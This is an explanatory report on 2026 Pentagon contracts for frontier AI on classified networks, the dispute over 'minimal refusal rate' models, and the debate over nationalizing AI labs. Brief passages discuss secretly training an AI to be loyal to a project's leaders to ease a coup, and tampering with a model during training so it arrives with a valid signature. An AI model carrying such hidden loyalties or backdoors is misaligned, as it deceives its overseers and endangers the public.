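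OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. Termination would be a severe remedy for a small violation, and the designation of Anthropic showed what a supplier might risk by defying the Pentagon.

### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

The Intercept's documents also started an argument about what OpenAI had agreed to a few weeks earlier. One document, labeled "P00003", is an expanded version of the 2025 prototype agreement. The work it lists includes testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defines as models that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by OpenAI and the government on February 6, indicates that OpenAI accepted the contents of an expanded P00003 that day.

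OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that the company had never agreed to that language. He said the document appeared to be an earlier Pentagon draft, and that OpenAI had rejected the phrase and the Pentagon had removed it before the two sides signed.

The government's account changed several times. When The Intercept asked whether the document was final, the Justice Department attorney representing the Pentagon in its lawsuit confirmed that it was the signed and executed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the attorney said to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to look into the matter.

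Trevor Tiedeman, an assistant to Emil Michael, then suggested the document might be a draft, but said he was unsure what it was or why the Pentagon had released it. He promised a full explanation and stopped replying. Days later, the attorney said the document "was not the final version" and that the government would provide the correct one, but gave no definite date. Pentagon spokesperson Jacob Bliss said the phrase was not in any "active" contract with OpenAI. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have released the correct document.

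Bliss's statement would be true even if the phrase had been in the February 6 version and the parties had dropped it three weeks later. Evans's denial would be false in that case, because he said OpenAI had never agreed to the phrase. A false denial would be a considerable risk for him, since the promised document would expose it. However, the Pentagon's lawyer initially confirmed the text, and the document containing it has no draft label. The signed paper from February 6 doesn't settle the matter, because it shows that OpenAI agreed to a version of P00003 but not necessarily this one.

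The February 27 contract has the same Mission Models heading, but the Pentagon blacked out everything under it. So OpenAI may still be building such models under a different definition.

OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the phrase, but its meaning is less certain. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, thinks it probably refers to a model with few or no safeguards. It could also describe a model more like Claude Gov, which Anthropic trained to refuse fewer requests involving classified material. The public version of ChatGPT would not help The Intercept rank targets for drone strikes, and an Air Force planner could reasonably want a model that would. But the definition has no exception for OpenAI's red lines, so the company had good reason to reject it.

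OpenAI could in principle train the model to refuse fewer requests and still enforce its limits by using separate classifiers to detect surveillance or weapons use. Whether it does so depends on the parts of the contract that remain secret.

### Google's agreement and its employees' protest

Google's deal became public on April 28, when The Information reported that the Pentagon could use Gemini on classified work for "any lawful government purpose". The deal amends Google's $200 million agreement from 2025, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026).

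Google's agreement also states that the technology "is not intended for", and "should not be used for", mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons without adequate human supervision and control. Experts told Nolan that this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon.

Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the legal research group LawAI, read Google's contract as requiring the company to remove any technical safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful. He said OpenAI's published terms contain no such duty and appear to include an actual guarantee against some kinds of surveillance. He added that less of OpenAI's contract was public, so other clauses could undermine its assurances. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge called Google's terms "strictly weaker" on the available evidence.

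As Bullock describes the clause on safeguards, Google has no final say over which filters stay. The Pentagon has a practical argument for the clause, because a filter designed for the public might stop a military doctor from asking how a nerve agent affects the body, and the doctor should not have to wait while Google considers an exception. But Google could have agreed to fix specific errors without promising to remove any safeguard that blocks a lawful use.

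#### The letter to Pichai

The day before the deal became public, roughly 600 Google employees asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work. Their letter warned that AI systems "can centralize power" and make mistakes, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). The signers included staff from Google's cloud business and Google DeepMind, which builds Gemini. Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai* (2026) reported that they were worried about lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

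The letter's signers had little time to affect the outcome. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* noted that The Information's report came out only hours after the letter, so Google may already have signed. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote on X that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. He called it "shameful" because Google had no veto over how the Pentagon used its models and had agreed to change its safety filters on request.

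Google defended the deal without changing it. It told reporters that it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of companies supporting national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* (2026) reported that a spokesperson repeated the company's view that nobody should use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Management told staff in a memo that Google "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to do so.

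The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan said the company had never clearly told its staff about the negotiations or the contract. The closest it came to replying was a memo on responsible AI and military partnerships that did not explicitly acknowledge the agreement. The researcher said that around 1,000 people had signed the letter by early May, but that many colleagues still hadn't heard of the deal. Some who had heard were uneasy that they could not see how the military would use their work.

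In 2018, several resignations and a petition with thousands of signatures helped persuade Google to leave Project Maven. Laura Nolan, an engineer who quit over that project, thinks employees now have less influence because of layoffs and because Google has shut down many of the internal mailing lists they used to organize. Google also had more to lose by refusing in 2026, after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

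The protests at OpenAI achieved more, leading to new contract wording within days. This may be partly because OpenAI's customers joined in, and a company can lose customers much faster than it can lose researchers. OpenAI had also published some of its contract, so critics could attack specific wording. By the time Google's deal came out, two competitors had already accepted a similar standard, and the researcher thought Google was hoping people had moved on.

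### The eight suppliers of May 1

On May 1, the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to deploy AI on its classified networks, and added Oracle a few hours later. The War Department's updated announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, lists the other seven as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. SpaceX is included because it had bought xAI.

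All eight companies are to provide AI at IL6 and IL7. DISA's table of Impact Levels ends at IL6, the level for secret data. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls IL7 a "semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems, so it probably refers to top secret networks and perhaps some with tighter restrictions.

DefenseScoop described eight signed agreements, but a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies were under contract and others were still working out the details. The Pentagon did not say when the models would be available or what it would pay for them. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) added that it was unclear how the military would use the tools.

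The Pentagon disclosed only one common term, which allows it to put the technology to "lawful operational use". Oracle (2026) wrote "lawful use" in its announcement, while Google's deal refers to "any lawful government purpose" and OpenAI's to "all lawful purposes". These phrases may mean the same thing, or "operational" could exclude some uses, such as research, but there is no way to know without the contracts.

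The eight companies supply different things. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have their own frontier models. Microsoft and Amazon already ran classified clouds, and Oracle offered AI on classified cloud networks. Nvidia is best known for the chips that run the models. Michael told CNBC that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner" and that the Pentagon wanted a mix of proprietary models, open-source models and infrastructure.

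Open-source models could remove the Pentagon's problem with usage policies almost entirely. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the Pentagon can run the model on its own machines and retrain it to refuse less. The company may set conditions in a license, but it has no safety systems or staff inside the network to enforce them.

Reflection, a startup backed by Nvidia, is the least obvious choice on the list because, as Warren noted in July, it had not yet publicly released a model. The Pentagon may have seen one privately or may have been securing a future supplier.

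### Questions from Congress

In their letters of March 25, the six senators asked each company nine questions and requested answers by April 3. They asked which models the Pentagon had received and whether the contracts required a person to supervise autonomous attacks. They also asked what the companies would do if the Pentagon used a model unlawfully, and whether any contract stopped the companies from telling Congress. The companies do not appear to have answered publicly.

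Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had questioned xAI's award in 2025, wrote to Hegseth on March 23 and again on July 6. In the second letter, she complained that the Pentagon had given Congress no details of the contracts beyond the standard of lawful use. She asked for the full terms of all eight companies' contracts, including changes either side had proposed in negotiations.

Answers to several of her questions would help settle disputes that the public record leaves open. She asked whether the eight sets of terms were identical, whether OpenAI's wording had changed between February 28 and May 1, and whether the Pentagon had offered any company narrower language than it offered Anthropic. Such an offer would undercut Hegseth's insistence that no supplier could set limits on the military. If OpenAI's terms had also been available to Anthropic, the Pentagon could more easily argue that Anthropic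 had been unreasonable.

Warren also asked about the Pentagon's use of the models, including whether it planned to change Directive 3000.09, whether it used AI to choose targets and how it checked the results. She asked whether it analyzed bulk data on Americans and whether the contracts allowed "incidental" surveillance, a possibility that the word "intentionally" leaves open in OpenAI's terms.

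She asked what criteria were used to select Reflection and whether any Pentagon official had communicated with Donald Trump Jr. or his representatives about the award. She did not allege in the letter that anyone had.

Warren asked for answers by July 20, unclassified as far as possible. No reply from Hegseth appears to be public. The Pentagon may have answered privately, since senators can receive classified briefings. So far, the public has learned more about the contract language from The Intercept's lawsuit and OpenAI's post than from anything the Pentagon has told Congress.

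## What has moved into cleared work and what has not

Much more is publicly known about how AI companies get models onto classified networks than about how the military uses them. As far as is known, the companies have always trained the underlying models outside those networks and then supplied finished copies. The table compares the four companies' arrangements, with Anthropic's shown as they stood before the Pentagon excluded it.

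| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure infrastructure | Amazon's cloud and Palantir's platform | Microsoft's clouds; a Los Alamos supercomputer | Google's own air-gapped cloud | Classified sites where xAI planned to install servers |
| Who holds the accreditation | Amazon and Palantir | Microsoft; presumably the laboratory for its own machine | Google | Not public |
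| Location of the classified copy of the weights | Amazon's cloud | Microsoft's cloud; the laboratory | Google's or the customer's data center | Probably those sites |
| Who may update the model | The Pentagon and cloud providers, after testing Anthropic's replacement | Microsoft or the laboratory; OpenAI says it updates its own classifiers | Google or the customer | xAI's cleared staff, with the customer's approval |
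| Cleared company staff | Yes | Yes | Very likely | Very likely |
| Customization | Claude Gov | "Mission Models", details redacted | No custom model announced | Custom models promised |
| Limits on use | Two contractual bans beyond the law | Lawful use, plus some contractual limits | Lawful use; other limits probably not binding | Lawful use; any other limits not public |

Google supplies both the model and the cloud and can run the data center, so it controls the most. Anthropic supplied only the model. But owning a secure cloud was not enough to win the work. Intelligence agencies run their classified models mainly on Amazon's cloud, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026). OpenAI was not yet on Amazon's cloud when it signed its Pentagon agreement in February 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with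 the Defense Department*. An agency that kept its files on Amazon's cloud could therefore use Claude there, but would have needed a connection to another company's secure cloud to use ChatGPT.

xAI seems to have planned to do more of the physical work itself than Anthropic or OpenAI. In an undated job ad, xAI's *Member of Technical Staff*, the company sought an engineer to mount servers in classified facilities, wire them together and get its AI running. The ad explains how a company can run a classified system when most of its engineers can't enter the building. Uncleared engineers write the software and package it with a digital signature. Once the package reaches the site, the cleared engineer checks the signature, installs the package, tests it and restores the old version if something goes wrong. If the network fails, xAI's network architect directs the repair while the cleared engineer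 types the commands. The ad has since closed, and it doesn't reveal how many such sites xAI had.

OpenAI says it can keep updating its classifiers after delivery, a role Anthropic never had with Claude Gov. But OpenAI needs the cooperation of the people who run the closed network to get the updates onto it.

The limits on use also depend on the agency. In May 2026, US officials said the White House had let the NSA keep using an Anthropic model despite the Pentagon's designation, and that the two sides were finalizing a classified contract. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the contract left out the phrase "any lawful use" and would bar use of the model on Americans' data. The White House wanted the contract to be a template for other companies. Officials thought the spy agencies could accept the restriction because the law already bars the NSA and CIA from gathering intelligence inside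 the United States. If the contract took effect, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, accepted a limit much like one the Pentagon had rejected.

### Facility clearances and cleared staff

Of the four companies, only Anthropic has a clearly documented facility clearance. Its top secret clearance appears in the order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. According to Anthropic, its employees still had their personnel clearances on March 9, 2026, six days after Hegseth signed the designation. This is weak evidence that officials still trusted the staff, because the government probably hadn't had time to review the clearances.

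OpenAI almost certainly has a facility clearance too. It advertised for a *Senior Special Programs Security Manager (CSSO/CPSO)* to manage security for its compartmented intelligence work and its special access programs, which have tighter restrictions than ordinary classified projects, and to oversee the accreditation of secure facilities. The duties in another OpenAI ad include helping with the construction of such facilities. A company without a clearance could not normally hold the classified material this work involves. OpenAI does not appear to have publicly confirmed the clearance or its level.

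Google very likely has a facility clearance for the business that runs air-gapped data centers for government agencies, since its employees maintain computers that hold classified information. This doesn't mean the Google DeepMind researchers who build Gemini have clearances.

The evidence for xAI is weaker. xAI advertised for a facility security officer (*Facility Security Officer*), but companies need one while applying for a clearance as well as after receiving it. The May 2026 list of suppliers for classified work in DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) includes SpaceX but not xAI, so the Pentagon may be relying on SpaceX's clearance.

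None of the four companies appears to have published how many cleared employees it has. The closest thing to a clue is OpenAI's job ad *Personnel Security Specialist*, which seeks someone to manage a "high-volume" queue of clearance and access requests. The queue could be long even with a modest number of employees, because each person may need separate paperwork for a clearance, for access to each program and for visits to secure sites.

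#### What the job ads require

Most of the ads for classified work are aimed at people who already have clearances. xAI's job installing servers required an active top secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence. It also required a counterintelligence polygraph, a lie-detector test with questions about topics such as spying and sabotage. The job required at least five years' experience and up to 75% travel, and paid $180,000 to $440,000 plus equity. A recruiter's ad on ClearanceJobs offered the same salary range for several xAI engineering jobs in Palo Alto and required US citizenship and an active top secret clearance.

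OpenAI's special programs manager must have similar access and may need a full-scope polygraph, which adds questions about personal conduct. OpenAI also required an active clearance for security engineers who work at customer sites, according to JobsGlitch's *Forward Deployed Security Engineer at OpenAI*.

The requirements were looser for some work on the models themselves. xAI advertised for a "cleared" engineer to evaluate and fine-tune models for government customers, but it preferred a clearance rather than requiring one. It may have struggled to find people with both the technical skills and a clearance, or expected them to do much of the work with unclassified data. A separate team that adapts Grok for civilian agencies needs no clearances, according to its *Member of Technical Staff* ad.

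Companies have a good reason to hire people who already have security clearances. A top secret clearance took about seven months in 2025, and AI companies often release a new model in less time. But former military and intelligence staff, who are likely to have clearances, usually haven't trained frontier models.

Citizenship is a harder problem for research teams. Ordinarily, only US citizens can get security clearances, although the government can give a foreigner with rare expertise limited access to information up to the secret level. A company that moved its main research program into a classified facility would have to exclude many of its foreign researchers or do without some of their work.

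In its dispute with Anthropic, the government argued that the company's hiring of foreign nationals made it a security risk. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, replied that its employees had undergone government clearance vetting. He added that, to his knowledge, Anthropic was the only AI company whose cleared staff had built the models meant for classified environments, poweredbyai.app reported.

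This only partly answers the objection, because the foreign employees the government was worried about would ordinarily be ineligible for clearances. Cleared staff may also have done only the fine-tuning for Claude Gov. A much larger group must have built the underlying model, and it probably included many people without clearances.

### Four kinds of work

An AI company could do four main kinds of work under clearance: running a finished model, adapting it to classified data, evaluating it with classified knowledge, and training its successor. There is strong evidence that companies run and evaluate models under clearance, but much weaker evidence that they adapt models or train new ones there.

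#### Running a finished model

Models from all four companies have run on classified systems, though in most cases another company or a government laboratory did much of the work. By September 2026, for example, military staff were using Grok in the Maven Smart System, which Palantir runs.

A shortage of chips has limited this work. In May 2026, the CIA, the NSA and other agencies could not properly test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT because their classified clouds lacked Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Anthropic's Mythos could run on the previous generation of chips, which is why the White House let the NSA keep using it. An agency may therefore choose a model partly because it works on the chips already installed.

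The White House approved a secret $9 billion request for more chips and the facilities to run them, though Congress still had to provide the money. The administration also shifted $800 million from other purposes to get some computing power sooner. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, there would have been a significant delay even with immediate funding, because the chips need liquid cooling and a lot of electricity. The companies also can't quickly convert an ordinary data center into one for classified work.

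#### Adapting a model to classified data

Anthropic and the government have adapted Claude for use with classified material, but there is no public evidence that they trained it on such material. Anthropic says it built Claude Gov using direct feedback from national security agencies, but an agency can give useful feedback without sharing classified material.

In March 2026, a defense official described plans to go further by training a copy of a company's model on classified data in an accredited data center, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which cites MIT Technology Review. The Pentagon would own the data, and company employees would see it only in rare cases and with the right clearance. The Pentagon planned to test the method first on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images. Engadget's *Defense Department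 reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data* explains that the result would be a separate version of the model for the military.

These reports describe a plan, and neither says that training on classified data had begun. Some may have started in secret since then. Agencies can also retrain open-source models in Microsoft's top secret cloud without help from a frontier company.

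Training a model on secrets makes it harder to control who sees them. Suppose only 30 analysts may read a spy's reports. A retrieval system can limit the reports to those analysts. If the agency trains the model on the reports instead, their contents become part of weights that serve every user, and someone without access might draw them out with the right question. The agency could train a separate version for the 30 analysts, but it would need more versions for other restricted groups and would have to train them all again when it adopted a new model.

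#### Evaluating a model with classified knowledge

In the best example, the National Nuclear Security Administration tested Claude for dangerous nuclear knowledge and gave Anthropic a list of warning signs it could use without learning the secrets behind them.

Evaluation is relatively easy to do under clearance because only the testers need to know the secrets. But a company may learn that its model failed without learning enough to fix it.

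In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access to new models to check for national security risks, according to MediaPost's *Google, Microsoft, xAI To Send Models To U.S. Government For Security Review*. These checks may use classified knowledge, but the agreement alone doesn't show that they do.

#### Training the next model

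There is no public evidence that any of the four companies has trained a frontier model from scratch in a classified facility. The known cases suggest that they train models elsewhere and move them in later. GPT-4, GPT-4o, o3, the early Claude models and Gemini 2.5 were all commercial products before they went onto classified systems. Claude Gov had extra training, but Anthropic started from an existing model.

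The chip shortage makes secret training even less likely. A frontier training run can use tens of thousands of advanced chips for months, while running a single copy of a finished model takes far fewer. In May 2026 the intelligence agencies didn't have enough of the right chips even to use the newest ChatGPT. Venado, the Los Alamos supercomputer that runs o3, has only 2,560 Nvidia chips.

A classified program to train a frontier model could still exist, since the government sometimes keeps even the existence of a special access program secret. An OpenAI ad for security staff mentions "sensitive R&D initiatives", but research and development covers much more than training a frontier model. Hiding such a large project would mean hiding its electricity supply, its chip orders and the absence of many well-known researchers from their usual work.

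The companies also have little need to train their main models in classified facilities. Models learn language, science and programming mostly from unclassified text, so the companies can do this training elsewhere and add classified material later. Protecting their methods and model weights would be a better reason to train in a classified facility.

### One model, two copies

Putting a model on a classified network does not protect the copies of its weights in the company's commercial data centers. While Los Alamos held a guarded copy of o3, for example, OpenAI was also running the model for its ordinary customers, so a thief could try to steal it from OpenAI's commercial systems instead.

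Suppose a thief has a 10% chance each year of stealing a model from a company's commercial data centers and, independently, a 1% chance of stealing an identical copy from a classified network. These numbers are invented. The chance that both copies stay safe for the year is 0.90 × 0.99, or 89.1%, so the chance that the thief gets the weights is 10.9%.

| Where the weights are | Yearly chance of theft |
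|---|---|
| Commercial data centers only | 10% |
| Both | 10.9% |
| Both, with perfect security on the classified network | 10% |
| Both, after halving the commercial risk | about 6% |
| Classified network only | 1% |

The classified copy slightly increases the total risk of theft because it gives thieves another copy to target. Even perfect security for that copy would only bring the risk back to 10%. Better protection for the commercial copy would reduce the risk much more.

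The classified network still protects the agency's questions, documents and answers. It can also protect changes to a model that exist only in the classified copy. Someone who stole the commercial model behind Claude Gov would get most of Claude Gov's abilities but not its extra training for national security work. If the Pentagon trained a model on secret reports and kept that version on the classified network, a theft from the company's data centers would not expose what the model had learned from the reports.

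The digital signature in xAI's process can show that nobody changed the software after the company signed it. But if someone tampered with the model earlier, while the company was training it on an unclassified system, the altered model would still arrive in the classified facility with a valid signature.

Limiting who can use a model doesn't solve this either. Anthropic first offered Mythos only to a small number of agencies, banks and other firms because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. This made misuse by customers less likely, but Anthropic still had to protect the weights wherever it trained and ran the model. To make a commercial model as secure as a classified one, a company would have to protect all those places to about the same standard, or stop running the model for the customers who help pay for the next model.

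## Do these contracts make nationalization unnecessary?

The answer depends on what people want nationalization to achieve. If they want the military and intelligence agencies to have the best AI, the government can already buy it. The contracts do much less to address fears that China will steal the models or that a few chief executives will become too powerful.

### A single government project

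In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an influential series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. One of them, *IV. The Project*, predicts that the US government will take charge of building superintelligence, AI much smarter than people. He expected this to be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028. A few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and electricity. He presents this mainly as a forecast, though he also thinks it is the only sane option.

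Security is his main reason. He thinks China could easily steal AI companies' methods and model weights, and that a private company probably could not stop Chinese intelligence agencies if they made the theft their top priority. The government would have to vet researchers strictly, monitor them constantly, limit their freedom to leave and guard the data centers. He writes that security alone is, in a sense, "sufficient to necessitate the government project".

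Aschenbrenner also doesn't want a chief executive to command what could become the world's most powerful weapon. He expects competing companies to neglect safety, whereas a single project with a lead over China could use some of that lead to make its AI safer.

The project Aschenbrenner describes would not require the state to own the AI companies. He suggests that they might work for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or form a joint venture with the government and the big cloud providers. In a footnote, he points out that private companies make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess a complete one, so his project would leave much more in private hands than the nuclear weapons program does.

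Aschenbrenner's project could therefore be set up through contracts, but they would have to be very different from those of 2025 and 2026. The Pentagon has bought the use of finished models from competing companies. His project would merge those companies' work and put the government in charge of what they train.

*An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable* disputes his forecast by comparing AI to electricity. Every tank factory needs electricity, but the government never ran a secret project to invent it. The government likewise simply buys steel, explosives and computers, and can protect its secrets and its technological lead without the expense of nationalizing these industries. The comparison fits AI as a general-purpose tool, but it fits less well for a model that is dangerous in itself, because a model, unlike a power grid, can be stolen by copying a file.

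### One project or several

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought address a related question in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most mental work as well as people. Their question is not strictly about ownership, since a single project could be private and a government could own several. But they expect a single project to have very close ties to the US government.

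"Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?" says it is very unclear whether merging the Western projects would be good or bad, but tentatively concludes that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. At present, each company has to sell good models to keep up with its competitors, which gives the public access to advanced AI. Competitors also have the expertise and the incentive to expose each other's misconduct. A single project would face neither pressure. Its leaders could keep the strongest systems for themselves, or secretly train the AI to be loyal to them, which would make a coup easier.

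The government could write rules to prevent this, such as requiring the project to let many companies sell its models. But Hadshar and Davidson doubt such rules would hold once the project had enormous power. Competition is more robust because a company that stops selling good products loses its customers.

Hadshar and Davidson also question whether a single AI project would reduce racing, because although American companies would no longer race each other, China might respond by speeding up its own work. They acknowledge that they could be wrong, for example if China lacks the chips to go faster. They also deny that a single project is inevitable, because the government can get deeply involved through defense contracts and public-private partnerships instead.

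Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores another possibility, in which several governments build AGI together. Forethought shared the papers as unfinished work and said it did not plan to continue most of it.

### Control without ownership

In *Soft Nationalization*, Cheng and Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis predict that the US government will gradually gain control of AI companies without buying or seizing them. They list 13 groups of "policy levers", including oversight of a company's daily operations, limits on its customers, security rules, control of its computing power and government shareholdings. They expect officials to use more of these levers as their security concerns grow, and to take full ownership only as a last resort.

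Cheng and Katzke think full nationalization is unlikely partly because of the companies' size. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion, and their AI research was closely tied to the rest of their business. A takeover would hurt shareholders and provoke fierce legal and political resistance. American officials also tend to believe that private competition produces better technology.

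A commenter named Akash replied that a government frightened enough of superintelligence would find a way around these legal and economic obstacles. Cheng and Katzke answered that the government probably wants control only over certain things, such as cyberweapons and China's access to the technology, and that owning the companies may add little to that control.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the president might use the Defense Production Act to make companies accept government contracts and to control the supply of computing power. If the government took most of the chips, nobody else could train a frontier model, even though the companies would still be private. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that a company could not easily escape by moving abroad, because export controls and emergency economic powers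 would let the government block the transfer of the company's money and model weights without a vote in Congress.

"Soft nationalization" is a useful term for this middle ground but hard to test as a forecast. The 13 groups cover almost everything a government might do to a company, so nearly any intervention would seem to confirm it. The more informative prediction is that officials will not take ownership even in a crisis.

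### Calls for ownership since February 2026

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic brought this debate to a wider public (The Cairo Review, *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*). In March, Palantir's Alex Karp warned that Silicon Valley would bring nationalization on itself if it took everyone's white-collar jobs and refused to help the military. Elon Musk replied "Good point," according to Futurism. In June, Karp predicted that full nationalization would become the mainstream position on the American left within two years (Constantin, 2026, *Palantir's Karp says Sanders will regret only asking for 50%*). Karp has a commercial interest in AI companies taking his warning seriously, because Palantir's military software depends on their models.

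President Trump has shown interest in partial government ownership. On June 5 he spoke of making "a partnership in this revolution". In *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026), Lichtenberg compared this to Senator Bernie Sanders's position. The government had already become the largest shareholder of the chipmaker Intel and the mining company MP Materials, according to Bloomberg Government's *Creeping Control of Military Industry Unsettles Some Lawmakers* (2026).

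Some of the new arguments for nationalization have little to do with military access. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) argues that AI should serve democratic values instead of corporate profits. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that oligarchs should not control it. A Pentagon contract would not satisfy any of these writers, because it pays the companies without changing who owns them.

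Adam Thierer argues in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) that people demand central control of every major new technology, and for much the same reasons, such as safety, security and jobs.

### The argument from contracts

The first argument that contracts are enough is that they give the government access to frontier models. Microsoft took 18 months to get GPT-4 into a top secret cloud, but OpenAI delivered o3 to Los Alamos about four months after announcing the plan. By 2026, agencies could choose among several companies' models. They still lacked the chips to run the newest ChatGPT, but nationalizing OpenAI would not have provided those chips.

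Competition also gave the Pentagon replacements for most of Claude's classified work within about six months, by officials' account.

The government also did not conscript anyone. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act but never did. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, thought the act's ambiguities could help either side. Researchers stayed with their employers and remained free to quit. However, the companies' consent was not entirely free, since Anthropic's rivals had seen what could happen to a company that refused.

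Nationalization would also cost far more than these contracts. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes, and buying Anthropic at that price would cost nearly as much as the Pentagon's annual budget. The four prototype agreements had a combined ceiling of $800 million, about 0.08% of Anthropic's valuation.

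Even if the government nationalized a lab, it might not get what it paid for. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard raises the problem of tacit knowledge, the know-how that researchers have never written down. The state can seize computers and model weights, but it can't easily make people do their best work.

The contracts are a strong argument that the government does not need to own AI companies to use their models. They do not show that nationalization is unnecessary for every purpose, because the government may need more than the use of finished models.

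### Building a model under clearance

None of the four companies is known to have trained a frontier model in a classified facility, so their contracts can't show whether a private company could do what Aschenbrenner describes.

His own examples suggest it could. Boeing developed bombers with the military while remaining a private company, and then used the technology in the 707 airliner. It can sell civilian jets to anyone but stealth fighters only to the government.

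An AI company would find it harder to keep its government and commercial businesses apart, because it sells much the same model to everyone. If OpenAI trained its next model in a classified facility and the government classified the weights, OpenAI could not sell the model to ordinary customers, who help pay for its research. The government would then have to cover the whole cost. OpenAI would also need the government's permission for each researcher it assigned to the project. It would still have private shareholders, but the government would control most of what mattered.

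If a company completed a frontier training run under clearance while keeping its investors and commercial business, that would be strong evidence that contracts can cover development too. The Pentagon's plan to train copies of commercial models on classified data would be a smaller test of whether companies can adapt a model in secret without disrupting their main work.

### Spies in the companies' own laboratories

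The published passages from the Pentagon agreements do not appear to require companies to better protect the copies of a model in their own data centers. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory. It also notes that a congressional advisory body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, has formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI".

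Government projects are not always secure. Soviet spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, gave away some of the Manhattan Project's most important secrets. Still, a government laboratory can vet and watch its staff in ways that a commercial company normally can't.

Hadshar and Davidson think the government could provide strong security to several companies, or require them to pay for it. They agree that a single project would be harder to steal from, because it would have fewer security systems that could fail and more money to spend on each. But it would also be a more attractive target.

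Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of four companies has an independent 10% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, so a merged project with a 10% risk would be much safer. But merging would make theft more likely if the larger target attracted enough attacks to push the risk above 34%. And if new security rules cut each company's risk to 2%, the chance of at least one theft would fall to about 8%, slightly below the merged project's 10%. The merged project could improve its security as well, so the comparison depends on how much better the government can protect one organization than four.

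The government could test this by having its own hackers attack each company, with permission, using the methods they expect from China. If the hackers stole the weights of a company that had made a serious effort to meet the government's standard, Aschenbrenner's case would be much stronger. If they failed at several companies, there would be little security reason to merge those companies.

### When a supplier refuses

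A company under contract can turn down work or decline to renew, as Anthropic showed. The Pentagon coped because other suppliers had similar models and raised fewer objections.

Officials were ready to accept a limit on surveillance to keep an Anthropic model at the NSA. The government could tolerate that compromise, but it might not always be able to find one. It would have more trouble if one company's models were far ahead of the rest and that company refused something the government considered vital.

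Hadshar and Davidson also worry about such a lead, especially if AI starts to automate AI research and the leading company pulls away from the others. They suggest requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and perhaps to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of its best model's effective computing power. Such regulations could preserve competition without a government takeover.

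Private AI companies can also refuse abusive government requests, a safeguard that would be lost if the government owned every leading AI company. Aschenbrenner would rather rely on courts, Congress and officers who disobey illegal orders. He thinks these checks have a far better record than AI companies' self-governance.

Events in 2026 partly support both sides. A court blocked much of the administration's retaliation against Anthropic, but another upheld the company's exclusion from the Pentagon. Congress has been less effective, and Senator Warren's requests for the contract terms appear to have received no public answer.

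The Pentagon could compare the models on its own tasks to judge whether a company's refusal endangers the military. If the second-best model usually does nearly as well as the best, officials can keep replacing suppliers that refuse. If it doesn't, or if every leading company refuses the same request, officials will have a stronger reason to compel a company to comply.

### The June 2026 export-control order

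On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals from using the company's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a license. The ban included foreign nationals who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The two models had the same underlying abilities, but Fable had more safeguards and was for general use. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

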